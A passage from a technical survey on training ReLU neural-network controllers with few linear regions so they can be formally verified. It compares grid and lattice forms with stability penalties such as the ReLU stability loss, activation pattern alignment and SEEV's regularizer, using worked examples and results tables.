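| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 30% | about 2 s |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 20% | under 1 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 16 | 254 | 6% | 151 s |
| QUAD | 12 | 1 | 412 | 11% | 1,054 s |

The learning curves, averaged over five trials, were similar to those of conventional networks. For verification, Tian and colleagues passed the affine laws to Flow*, a tool that encloses the reachable states of a system with a known formula. The enclosures are still approximate because the plants are nonlinear, but the controller adds no approximation error. They compared their method with Polar and Verisig 2.0, two tools that approximate a conventionally trained network. Their method verified all 26 test cases, while Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 verified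 nine. Verisig 2.0 cannot handle ReLU networks.

The speedup of up to 438 times reported in the abstract is over Verisig 2.0 running on one core, for a tanh network with four layers of 200 neurons. The most relevant comparison here is with Polar on ReLU networks, where the speedup ranges from 1.4 to 33 times in the cases Polar finished. The new enclosures were also much tighter than Polar's on the B2 and Tora benchmarks, but all three tools gave similar results on B1 and B3 to B5.

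On the quadrotor task, Polar and Verisig 2.0 ran out of time after two control steps, while the new method covered 15 steps in about 18 minutes. However, the quadrotor controller has only one box, so each of its three commands follows a single affine law. This shows that the task does not need a piecewise controller. Whether a grid works in 12 dimensions remains untested, and even two intervals per variable would give 4,096 boxes.

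A limit on the number of regions determines how finely a grid can divide the state variables. If the limit is 6,196, a controller with four state variables can have eight intervals per variable, or 4,096 boxes. With 17 state variables, two intervals each would give 131,072 boxes, so the engineer has to leave some variables undivided. Splitting only 12 of them in two gives 4,096 boxes. A ReLU network with 12 neurons also has at most 4,096 regions, but training can orient its boundaries in any direction, while the engineer fixes the grid's edges in advance.

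### Sizing a network from the number of affine laws

The number of pieces a controller needs can sometimes be estimated from the control problem. At every step, model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of commands that minimizes a cost over a finite horizon, then applies only the first command. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the resulting control law is continuous and piecewise affine, so a large enough ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. *AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes a sufficient network size without first solving for the law.

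The network has a form called a two-level lattice. It computes N affine functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N of the state and combines them as

u = max over i = 1, …, M of (min over j in sᵢ of ℓⱼ(x)),

where each sᵢ is a subset of the N functions. Every continuous piecewise-affine function can be written this way. The saturated part of the three-neuron controller is max(−1, min(v, 1)), with N = 3 functions (−1, v and 1) and the two subsets {−1} and {v, 1}. At every state the output equals one of the N functions, so N is a hard limit on the number of distinct laws.

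ReLUs can compute the maximum of two numbers:

max(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)].

The minimum works similarly, and a tree of such units handles longer lists. However, a converter that works from the weights would find extra regions, because the neuron ReLU(a + b) switches where a + b = 0, even though the maximum does not change its law there. For example, max(v, 0.5) has two laws but three activation patterns, with boundaries at v = 0.5 and v = −0.5. It is better to split the domain only where two of the functions ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are equal, because the order of the functions, and hence the active law, stays the same between those boundaries.

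AReN estimates N by counting sets of active limits, which are limits that the planned commands or outputs exactly reach. Each piece of the MPC law belongs to one such set. With l outputs, m commands and a horizon parameter N_c, the problem has ρ = 2lN_c + 2m(N_c + 1) limits and at most 2^ρ sets. For one output, one command and N_c = 5, that gives 22 limits and about 4.2 million sets. AReN rules out many of these with a feasibility test that does not involve the state. A satisfiability solver generates a candidate set, and a linear program checks it.

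The estimate counts every law, but it is too high because some sets pass the test although no state produces them, and others give the same law. For example, every set in which a single command is at its upper limit gives the same constant. In Ferlez and Shoukry's tests, the estimate was about a tenth of 2^ρ. Computing it took less than 1.5 minutes when they varied the number of plant states, and less than 1.5 hours for a problem with 100 states and more than 300,000 estimated regions.

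The number of subsets, M, makes the network much larger. Ferlez and Shoukry bound M by the number of parts into which hyperplanes can cut the state space, but they use N as the number of hyperplanes, although N affine functions can cross pairwise along up to N(N − 1)/2. For example, four functions of one variable can cross at six points and so have seven different orderings, while the formula gives five. An engineer who relies on the proof should therefore use N(N − 1)/2. For ten affine laws and four state variables, the published formula gives M = 386 and a network of about 15,000 ReLUs. With 45 hyperplanes, M rises to 164,221 and the network to about 6.6 million ReLUs.

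AReN guarantees that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training will find them. Ferlez and Shoukry timed the estimate of N but trained no controllers. Training looks difficult because the choice of subsets is discrete. The layer that selects the functions must contain only 0s and 1s, with exactly one 1 in each row, and gradient descent does not preserve this structure. If training can change this layer freely, each input of each minimum can become a different function, and the limit rises from N laws to N·M.

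For nonlinear plants the sizes are larger still. In *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020) assume only that some controller meets the specification with a margin, and that its command never changes more than K times as fast as the state. They lay a fine grid over the state space and count the pieces needed to interpolate any such controller. On the box of the three-neuron example, with K = 3 and an accuracy of 0.1, their formula gives 288,000 pieces. The saturated law satisfies the same assumption on K and has three pieces. *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) uses the same lattice form, with one lattice in parallel for each command.

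The lattice form is more attractive for verification than for training. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, prove that, for a linear plant with a fixed number of states, the exact set of states reachable in one step can be computed in time polynomial in the lattice's size, N. The number of polytopes in that set grows at most like N²ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. An approximate version ran up to 5,000 times faster than NNV, a general verification tool, on the same networks. Its boxes around the reachable states had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so they were sometimes looser. The networks came from a verification competition's benchmark, and the speedup doesn't measure how well a lattice controller can be trained.

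### Choosing a form and recognising failure

A single affine law is worth training before any of these forms. Tian and colleagues start their search there, and one law was enough for B1 and the quadrotor. If one law is not enough, a grid suits plants with few state variables and actuators that tolerate small jumps in the command, and it trains much like a conventional network. A small ReLU network is better for more state variables or when the command has to be continuous, but the engineer should plan for several training runs. For a controller that imitates MPC, AReN's estimate is a useful quick test even without building the lattice. The exact law fits if the estimate is below the limit on distinct laws, and it may still fit if the estimate is above the limit, because the estimate counts too many.

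Poor returns can mean that the form is too restrictive or that training went badly. Training a larger network with the same algorithm helps to distinguish these causes, as does trying a different form with a similar number of pieces, like π-PRL on HalfCheetah. A single run could easily mislead, since the standard deviation between runs is 15% of the mean for the six-neuron policies on Ant. Orfanos and Lelis evaluated the best policy found during each run, which tends to give higher returns than evaluating the last one. Adding neurons does not always raise returns. On Swimmer, the 32-neuron policies scored lower than the six-neuron ones and varied far more.

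A piece that the controller never uses is another sign of trouble. In a small ReLU network, this can be a neuron that is stable over the whole domain, and losing one of six neurons halves the largest possible number of leaves. For lattices, Ferlez and Shoukry call a network non-degenerate if each of its N functions is the output on some open set of states. Adding the function −2 to the saturated controller, as max(−1, min(v, 1), −2), breaks this condition because −2 is never the largest term. The unused function still adds verification time because it equals v along the line v = −2, which splits one of the three strips in two.

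On a grid, the risk is in boxes that no training run enters. The network still has an affine law in each of them, extrapolated from the boxes it was trained on, and the verifier must check that law too. If verification fails only in such boxes, the engineer can start some training episodes there, or remove the boxes from the domain if the plant can never reach them.

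## Penalties that make neurons stable

An engineer can also start with more neurons than the limit allows and add a term to the training loss that penalizes unstable ones. Training then determines which neurons keep switching. With one hidden layer and four state variables, 32 unstable neurons allow up to 41,449 regions, but if half of them become stable, the maximum drops to 2,517. Researchers developed the penalties described here for image classifiers, to make neurons stable on a small set of inputs around each image. For conversion, neurons must be stable over the controller's whole domain, which is a much stronger requirement.

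### The ReLU stability loss

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, proposed a penalty that needs only a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each pre-activation. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is stable. The function sign(u)·sign(l) equals 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one, but gradient descent cannot use it because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth function and reverse the sign, so that smaller values are better:

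−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is negative for an unstable neuron, which puts the penalty between −0.76 and 1, and positive for a stable one, which puts it between −1 and −0.76. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus a weight λ times the sum of the penalty over all neurons.

Interval arithmetic supplies the bounds. For a neuron with bias b and weights wⱼ on the neurons of the previous layer, whose own bounds are lⱼ and uⱼ,

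u = Σⱼ [max(wⱼ, 0)·max(uⱼ, 0) + min(wⱼ, 0)·max(lⱼ, 0)] + b,

l = Σⱼ [max(wⱼ, 0)·max(lⱼ, 0) + min(wⱼ, 0)·max(uⱼ, 0)] + b.

The upper bound combines each positive weight with the largest possible input and each negative weight with the smallest, and the lower bound does the opposite. Both formulas consist of matrix products and maxima, so backpropagation can compute their gradients with respect to the weights.

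Neuron 3 of the running example has bounds of −0.4 and 1.4 on the box. Their product is −0.56, and the penalty is −tanh(0.44) = −0.41. Raising the bias from 0.5 to 1.0 shifts the bounds to 0.1 and 1.9, and the penalty falls to −tanh(1.19) = −0.83. The neuron is now always on, which leaves three regions. The command changes by at most 0.025.

For a first-layer neuron on this box, the bounds are b − s and b + s, where s is the sum of the absolute weights, so u·l = b² − s². Gradient descent on the penalty therefore moves the bias away from zero and shrinks the weights. For neuron 3, each weight initially shrinks 1.8 times as fast as the bias grows. If gradient descent used only the penalty and took small steps, the neuron would become stable at a bias of about 0.61, with weights of about 0.15 and −0.45.

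### Results on image classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested the penalty on classifiers for MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each test image, an MILP verifier had 120 seconds to prove that changing each pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot change the predicted class. Provable accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds. All the networks below also had an L1 penalty on their weights and some pruning, so the differences are due to the stability loss alone.

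| Dataset and ε | Unstable neurons per image | Mean solving time | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94 → 98.68% | 91.58 → 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% |
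| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% |

On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. A higher penalty weight of 5·10⁻⁴ reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without the penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by 1.00 point.

The tradeoff is much worse in the last row, where the penalty nearly tripled provable accuracy but lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. The network also became less robust. Attacks and counterexamples show that the original network can be robust on at most 31% of the images, and the penalized one on at most 23%. Provable accuracy rose because the verifier finished in time on many more images. The penalty could likewise make a controller easier to verify but worse at its task.

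### Comparing ways to stabilize neurons

Verifiers have improved considerably since 2018. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) found in *Training for Verification* that 89% of the problems in a 2022 verification competition could be solved within 30 seconds. They therefore built harder problems, choosing radii at which about half the properties hold, and used them to compare three ways of making neurons stable during training.

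The first method is the ReLU stability loss. The second, Bias Shaping, changes the biases directly. Every few training batches, it ranks the unstable neurons by how far their bounds would have to shift to make them stable, which is the smaller of u and −l. It then shifts the biases of the few neurons closest to stability, each by its own distance. In the running example, neuron 3 ranks first with a distance of 0.4, while neurons 1 and 2 both have a distance of 2. Bias Shaping therefore raises neuron 3's bias from 0.5 to 0.9.

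The third method, Stable Pruning, ranks unstable neurons by u alone and sets the weights and biases of those with the smallest u to zero. Training then continues so that the remaining neurons can compensate. Stable Pruning would also choose neuron 3, whose upper bound of 1.4 is the smallest of the three. Before compensation, removing this neuron changes the command by up to 0.07, while Bias Shaping's shift changes it by at most 0.02.

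All three methods need an estimate of each neuron's range, and Xu, Mozumder and colleagues combined each method with six estimators. The first two rely only on sampling. One uses the pre-activations of the training batch, and the other adds random points near each training input. The third uses plain interval arithmetic, and the fourth is a symbolic version that carries expressions in the inputs through the network so that some terms cancel. The last two are versions of a tool called auto_LiRPA, which compute tighter linear bounds but need more computation.

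The researchers trained three classifiers five times for each combination, and gave three leading verifiers up to 300 seconds for each of 50 properties per network. The results differed greatly between networks:

- On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, the stability loss with interval arithmetic raised the share of stable neurons by more than 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy. One verifier became 14 times faster.
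- On an MNIST network with six such layers, the stability loss with symbolic intervals raised the share by 55 points.
- On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, most neurons were already stable, and the best method, Stable Pruning, added only about one point.

Across all combinations, the verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems without a loss of accuracy. On the two-layer network, allowing accuracy to drop by about one point let Bias Shaping stabilize another 7% of the neurons, and the largest speedup was more than 30-fold.

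Tighter bounds did not reliably give better networks. Depending on the problem, the best results came from estimating bounds with the training batch, interval arithmetic or symbolic intervals. The tightest estimator made training with the stability loss more than five times as long, and neither version of auto_LiRPA was practical with this loss on the convolutional network. The training batch did well even though it gives no guaranteed bounds, which is encouraging for controllers because sampling takes little time. However, the final count still has to come from a method that covers every state.

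### Neuron behaviour consistency

A penalty can also compare the network's behaviour at two inputs, without computing any bounds. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, call a neuron consistent between inputs x and x′ if its pre-activation has the same sign at both. Since a count of consistent neurons has no useful gradient, they compare the vectors of pre-activations zᵢ(x) and zᵢ(x′) in each hidden layer i by their cosine similarity:

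S(x, x′) = Σᵢ cos(zᵢ(x), zᵢ(x′))/γᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ. The factor γᵢ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest and so on, so small layers count most. For each training image, the algorithm starts from a random x′ within the radius ε and takes ten gradient steps to minimize S. The training loss is the classification loss minus β times the resulting S, with β between 1 and 5.

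The table gives results for the largest MNIST network, which has about 2 million parameters, trained with each method for ε = 0.3. TRADES and Madry are standard methods for training robust classifiers and have no stability term. Each cell shows the share of stable neurons, then the share of properties that a verifier proved.

| Radius in verification | Consistency | ReLU stability loss | TRADES | Madry |
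|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.1% / 96.6% | 48.4% / 86.0% | 78.4% / 94.5% | 69.3% / 87.8% |
| 0.2 | 68.7% / 46.3% | 4.3% / 1.5% | 17.2% / 2.3% | 10.0% / 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 52.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Test accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.3% for all four. The consistency penalty lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10, where the largest network reached 64.9%, compared with 74.1% for the stability loss. When Liu and colleagues tuned the methods to equal accuracy, the consistency penalty still did better. On the smallest CIFAR-10 network, at 75.0% accuracy, 46.3% of the neurons were stable and the verifier proved 33.0% of the properties, compared with 8.5% and 1.5% for the stability loss.

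These comparisons probably make the stability loss look weaker than it is. Liu and colleagues report that only 2.4% of neurons were stable when they used it on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues trained a network with the same layer sizes for the same radius and found that about 98% of neurons were stable (all but about 102 of 4,804). Liu and colleagues' baseline may have lacked the L1 penalty and pruning that Xiao and colleagues used, and different bounds may also account for some of the gap.

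A controller would need a different version of S. The Kullback–Leibler term applies only to probabilities, and replacing it with the difference between two commands would penalize the controller for responding to the state. Neurons with large pre-activations also dominate the cosine. Between the states (0.2, 0.9) and (0.2, 1) of the running example, neuron 3 switches off, but the cosine is still 0.999. Between the opposite corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the command changes from one limit to the other, the cosine is −0.78. If the search for x′ covered the whole box, the penalty would therefore act mainly on the two neurons that limit the command and hardly at all on neuron 3.

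### From small balls to the whole domain

In these experiments, a neuron is stable if it stays on or stays off throughout a ball around one input, meaning all inputs that differ from it by at most ε in each coordinate. The same neuron may be on throughout one ball and off throughout another, in which case it switches somewhere between them. A network can therefore have many linear regions even if a high share of its neurons are locally stable.

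In the three-neuron controller, neuron 3 is unstable in about 5% of balls of radius 0.05 around states drawn uniformly from the box, and neurons 1 and 2 are each unstable in about 7%. By the measure that Liu and colleagues use, about 93% of the neurons are stable, but none is stable over the whole box, and the controller has six regions.

Training on a local penalty moves the switching lines away from the training states, but it removes regions only if a line leaves the domain entirely. For example, if training raises the bias of neuron 3 to 0.85, the neuron is off only in a triangle at the corner (−1, 1), which covers 0.2% of the box, and it is unstable in fewer than 1% of the balls. But neuron 1's switching line cuts this triangle in two, so the controller still has five regions. Researchers have even seen a stability-oriented penalty increase the number of regions.

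For classifiers, small balls are the right sets because robustness is a local property. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues point out that a classifier robust over its full input domain would have to give a constant output. Controllers often need local checks too, for example to bound how far sensor noise can change the command. Local stability directly helps an MILP verifier that checks a small set of states, but it doesn't help in the same way with a decision tree for the whole domain.

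For conversion, the engineer can compute the bounds over the whole domain instead. This takes less computation than the local version because the bounds depend only on the weights and the box, so the engineer computes them once per training step rather than once per training state. In a network with one hidden layer, the bounds are also exact, so the number of neurons that the penalty treats as unstable is the k in the bound R(k, n).

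### Saturation and the scale of the weights

When applied to the whole box, the penalty discourages every neuron from switching, including those that the controller needs to switch. The pre-activation of neuron 1, v + 1, ranges from −2 to 4, and that of neuron 2 ranges from −4 to 2. The product of the bounds is −8 for each neuron, so each penalty is −tanh(−7), or almost exactly 1, the worst possible value. If training made both neurons stable, the command would no longer saturate.

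In this example, however, the gradient of the penalty is almost zero for neurons 1 and 2, because tanh is almost flat at −7. The derivative with respect to the bias has a size of 0.000007 for these two neurons and 0.83 for neuron 3. The penalty therefore stabilizes neuron 3 and leaves the saturation alone, which is what an engineer would want.

This protection depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing the weights and bias of neuron 1 by 4 and multiplying its output weight by 4 does not change the controller or its regions. But the pre-activation now ranges from −0.5 to 1, the penalty falls from 1 to −0.46, and its gradient is no longer negligible. An optimizer can likewise lower the penalty by shrinking pre-activations without making any neuron stable. Because the penalty can fall without reducing the number of regions, the engineer should also track the number of unstable neurons.

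A safer way to protect the saturation is to build the command limits from fixed-weight ReLUs in the last layers, as in 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(v + 1)), and exclude these neurons from the penalty. The trained neurons before them then only have to produce the unsaturated control law v.

### Loose bounds in deeper layers

Interval bounds can be loose from the second layer on, so the penalty also acts on neurons that are already stable. In the earlier example, ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1), the neuron never switches, but its interval bounds of −2 and 4 make the penalty almost 1.

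Xiao and colleagues tighten the bounds by replacing each neuron that is certain to be on with its affine expression, so that terms from earlier layers can cancel. On the part of the box where both state variables are at least 0.5, v lies between 1.5 and 3, and both first-layer neurons are on. Plain interval arithmetic gives the second-layer pre-activation a range of 0.5 to 3.5. With the substitution, the pre-activation becomes (v + 1) − (v − 1), which is 2. On the whole box the substitution does not help, because neither neuron is always on.

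On an MNIST network trained with the penalty for ε = 0.1, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by 0.9% in the second layer and 128.5% in the third. With the substitution, the third-layer overestimate was 29.4%. When training used looser bounds, the penalty sometimes failed to reduce the number of unstable neurons. For ε = 0.2, networks trained with plain interval arithmetic had 217 unstable neurons, compared with 198 for networks trained without the stability loss. For ε = 0.3, the counts were 179 and 161.

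If interval arithmetic labels many more neurons unstable than switch among a large sample of states, the bounds may be loose. Some of the difference may come from rare switches that the sample missed. Linear programs or MILPs can settle these cases by computing tighter ranges. Running them at every training step would take too long, but a few checks during training are practical for a small controller. Another sign of loose bounds is that control performance falls without a matching fall in the number of neurons that really switch.

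Splitting the domain into sub-boxes gives tighter bounds. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a verifier based on the related observation that many neurons that switch somewhere in the input space are stable on the smaller subproblems that arise during verification. In the running example, each of the three neurons is unstable in only two of the box's four quadrants.

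If the converter then treats each sub-box separately, only the neurons that are unstable in a sub-box add pieces there. For a one-layer controller with four state variables and 32 unstable neurons, halving the range of every variable gives 16 sub-boxes. If only 8 neurons are unstable in each, there are at most 16 × 163 = 2,608 pieces in total, compared with at most 41,449 for the undivided domain. With many more state variables, the engineer could divide the ranges of only some of them, as with a grid of affine laws.

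Sub-boxes also make the products u·l smaller, which weakens the accidental protection of the saturation. For neuron 1, the penalty averaged over the four quadrants has a derivative of about 0.3 with respect to the bias, more than 40,000 times the value for the whole box. With sub-boxes, the weight λ should therefore be lower, or the saturation neurons should be fixed and left out of the penalty.

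### Collapse to one affine law

If λ is too high, every neuron can become stable over the domain, leaving a single affine law. In the running example, shifting the biases of neurons 1 and 2 by 2 would make neuron 1 always on and neuron 2 always off. Once neuron 3 is also stable and training has adjusted the output constant, the controller is roughly u = v. Its commands lie between −3 and 3, compared with −1 and 1.07 for the original controller.

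Collapse is easy to detect because all sampled states have the same activation pattern and the controller performs no better than a single affine law trained for comparison. Losing one layer is less serious in a deeper network. If all neurons in that layer are stable, the layer is affine, but neurons in the other layers can still switch.

Reversing a collapse is harder because a neuron that is off over the whole domain outputs zero at every state. The control loss then has no gradient with respect to that neuron's weights and bias, so lowering λ does not bring it back. A neuron that is always on still receives a gradient and can start switching again. Saving the weights before each increase of λ lets the engineer return to them if too many neurons switch off.

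Increasing the penalty gradually also lets the control loss shape the important neurons first. Early in training, when pre-activations are often small, the penalty has a strong gradient for neurons that would later provide saturation. By the time the controller works, their products u·l may be large enough that this gradient fades. Results from Xiao and colleagues give some support for adding the penalty late. To save time on CIFAR-10, they added the stability loss only in the last 20% of training, and the same schedule made no significant difference on MNIST.

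They chose λ by a line search, which gave values around 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and 1 to 2·10⁻³ on CIFAR-10. These values do not transfer to a controller, whose loss may have a completely different scale. The engineer can instead start at zero and raise λ in steps, counting the unstable neurons on the domain after each step. With a three-minute budget per candidate, as in the earlier estimate for four state variables, the engineer can stop raising λ once 20 unstable neurons remain.

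## Penalties on changes of activation pattern

A penalty can also target linear regions more directly, by discouraging differences between the activation patterns at pairs of states. Like the neuron consistency penalty, it needs no bounds on the pre-activations. Two such penalties appeared in 2024, both designed to reduce the number of regions a verifier must handle. The tests used safety certificates and learned dynamics models, so the results are only indirect evidence about controllers. A safety certificate is a function of the state with a level set that marks states from which the system can stay safe. A dynamics model predicts the plant's next state.

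### Activation pattern alignment

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, introduced activation pattern alignment for networks that an MILP verifier has to check. The algorithm computes the penalty in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a training state x, which gives a second state x̃. Yang and colleagues used σ = 0.1.
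2. Run the network at both states and multiply each hidden neuron's two pre-activations, p = z(x)·z(x̃). The product is negative if the neuron is on at one state and off at the other.
3. For each neuron, compute min(p, 0) / min(p̄, −ε). Here p̄ has the same value as p, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. The small number ε = 0.0001 prevents division by zero.
4. Add up the results over all hidden neurons, average over the batch and multiply by a coefficient α.

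A neuron that keeps its sign contributes 0, because the numerator is zero. A neuron that flips contributes 1 if the product of its two pre-activations is −ε or lower, because the numerator and denominator are then equal. Pre-activations of 0.1 and −0.05, whose product is −0.005, therefore contribute 1, as do 2 and −2. A flip contributes less only when the product lies between −ε and 0. For 0.01 and −0.005, for example, it contributes 0.5. Apart from such cases, the penalty equals α times the average number of neurons that flip when noise moves the state.

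Backpropagation treats the denominator as constant because a plain count of flips would have no useful gradient. For pre-activations of 0.1 and −0.05, the gradients are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/(−0.05) = −20, so gradient descent lowers the first and raises the second twice as strongly. The bias affects both equally, so its gradient is 10 − 20 = −10 and it rises. This moves the switching line towards the closer of the two states and, if the update is large enough, past it, so that both states end up on the same side.

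### Boundary density and the number of regions

Noise flips a first-layer neuron only if it carries the state across the neuron's switching line. With two state variables and states drawn uniformly from the domain, the expected number of flips per state is roughly

0.8 · σ · (total length of the switching lines) / (area of the domain).

The factor 0.8 is √(2/π), and the formula ignores effects at the edge of the domain. With more state variables, surface area replaces length and volume replaces area. The penalty therefore measures the density of region boundaries around the training states. If the states are not uniformly distributed, boundaries in densely sampled parts of the space count more.

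In the three-neuron example, the switching lines of neurons 1 and 2 are each 2.24 long, the line of neuron 3 is 1.49 long, and the box has an area of 4. With σ = 0.1, this gives about 0.12 flips per state. Neuron 3 causes a quarter of these flips, although it doubles the number of regions from three to six. If it switched along 2x₁ + x₂ = 5/3 instead, its line would have the same length and the penalty would be about the same, but the controller would have only four regions because all three lines would be parallel.

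The mismatch is greatest for lines that cut off a corner. In the earlier case where raising the bias of neuron 3 to 0.85 left five regions, the neuron's line is only 0.19 long and causes 4% of the flips. A network can therefore have a low penalty and still have many small regions near the edges of the domain.

The gradient also shrinks the weights. For a line well inside the domain, each state of a flipping pair is equally likely to be the closer one, so the gradient's effects on the bias cancel on average and only the shrinking remains. If the weights shrink while the bias stays fixed, the line moves away from the origin and eventually leaves the domain, unless it passes through the origin, in which case it does not move. In the example, the line of neuron 3 leaves the box once its weights have shrunk to 56% of their original size, while the weights of neurons 1 and 2 have to shrink to a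 third.

Relative to their size, the weights of neuron 3 also shrink about seven times as fast under plain gradient descent, because this rate is proportional to the length of the line divided by the squared norm of the weights. The penalty alone would therefore remove neuron 3 before the saturation. As with the ReLU stability loss, this order depends on the scale of the weights. After the same rescaling of neuron 1 by a factor of 4, its relative rate is 16 times as high and exceeds that of neuron 3.

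### SEEV's regularizer

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed the penalty in *SEEV* for control barrier functions. A barrier function b is a safety certificate that is positive inside a set of states and negative outside. The set must contain no unsafe state, and at each point of its boundary, where b = 0, some available command must keep the state from leaving. *SEEV* works in continuous time, where a trajectory can leave the set only through its boundary. To verify that the state can stay in the set, the verifier therefore checks only the linear regions that meet b = 0. The penalty aims to reduce the number of these regions, which the paper calls boundary hyperplanes.

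The penalty uses only training states near the boundary, which are those with |b(x)| ≤ 1 in the experiments. An unsupervised learning method groups them into five clusters. For each state, the algorithm replaces every neuron's on/off value by a smooth one,

σₖ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·z)), with k = 4,

and collects these values in a vector φ(x). Within a cluster of N states, the penalty is

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖²,

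and the total is the average over the clusters. The double sum equals twice the variance of φ within the cluster, so an implementation does not have to go through all the pairs.

Without clusters, the penalty would push the whole boundary towards one activation pattern. In a single linear region, b is affine, so b = 0 is flat, but a barrier around an obstacle needs surfaces that face in several directions. Clustering allows a different pattern on each part of the boundary.

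The two penalties can rate the same pair of states very differently. The table shows the contribution of one neuron, leaving out the coefficients:

| Pre-activations at the two states | Does the neuron flip? | Activation pattern alignment | SEEV, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 2 | no | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 and −0.05 | yes | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 and −2 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |

SEEV's penalty is seven times higher for the first pair than for the second, although of these two only the second pair has points in different regions. The penalty is also high for the third pair, but its gradient is close to zero because the sigmoid is almost flat at 2 and −2. Neurons whose pre-activations are far from zero and have opposite signs at the two points are therefore hard to change, as are saturated neurons under the ReLU stability loss.

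A larger k brings the smooth values closer to a true on/off pattern. On a spacecraft task, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 3,842 boundary regions with k = 1, 3,523 with k = 2 and 3,265 with k = 4. With k = 8, there were 1,984, but just one of three training runs produced a valid barrier function. They attribute the failures to exploding gradients.

### How many regions the penalties remove

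Yang and colleagues tested activation pattern alignment on nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Their safety certificate is a value function V(x), the largest value a constraint function h reaches on the trajectory from x. A state is acceptable if h ≤ 0 there, so a trajectory that starts with V(x) ≤ 0 never violates the constraint. The networks for V and the plant's dynamics each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

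In every test except Robot Dog, the researchers designed the controller by hand as a linear law with command limits. Robot Dog is a four-legged robot with a neural network policy. Yang and colleagues fitted one network to the robot and its policy together, so the penalty did not act on the policy itself.

The researchers compared region counts by drawing a million states uniformly and counting the distinct activation patterns. The penalty reduced the count about fivefold in dynamics networks (averaged over five tasks) and about fourfold in value networks (averaged over seven). The true reductions may be larger, because sampling misses more regions in a network that has more of them. A network with m = 64 neurons and n = 4 inputs could have around 700,000 regions by the estimate mⁿ/n!, too many for a million samples to find them all.

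The fivefold reduction increased prediction error. In dynamics networks, the count fell quickly as α rose from 0 to 0.001, then more slowly up to 0.1, while the mean squared error grew at an increasing rate. Yang and colleagues recommend values between 0.001 and 0.01. For value networks, they measured the share of truly safe starting states that the verified network recognizes. This share fell slowly at first and then more steeply, and they recommend an α of about 0.0001. Even within this one study, the recommended values differ by a factor of 10 to 100 between the two types of network, which suggests that a controller would need its own sweep of α.

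Yang and colleagues used the penalty only during pre-training. They then fine-tuned the value network without it, on states that violated the safety conditions. Fine-tuning a controller this way could add regions, so an engineer should count them again afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues tested different weights for their penalty on two tasks. The obstacle task has a drone with three state variables avoid a tree trunk, and the spacecraft task has a vehicle with six state variables approach a target. The next table gives the number of boundary regions for each penalty weight. Coverage is the share of the safe states that lie inside the barrier, and the last column divides the coverage at weight 50 by the coverage without a penalty.

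| Task and hidden layers | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 | Coverage without penalty | Relative coverage at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 2 × 8 | 26 | 25 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 89.5% | 1.006 |
| Obstacle, 2 × 16 | 116 | 119 | 111 | 98 | 83.7% | 1.055 |
| Obstacle, 4 × 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 91.9% | 0.937 |
| Obstacle, 4 × 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 87.8% | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft, 2 × 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 98.6% | 1 |
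| Spacecraft, 4 × 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 98.6% | 1 |
| Spacecraft, 2 × 16 | – | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | – | – |

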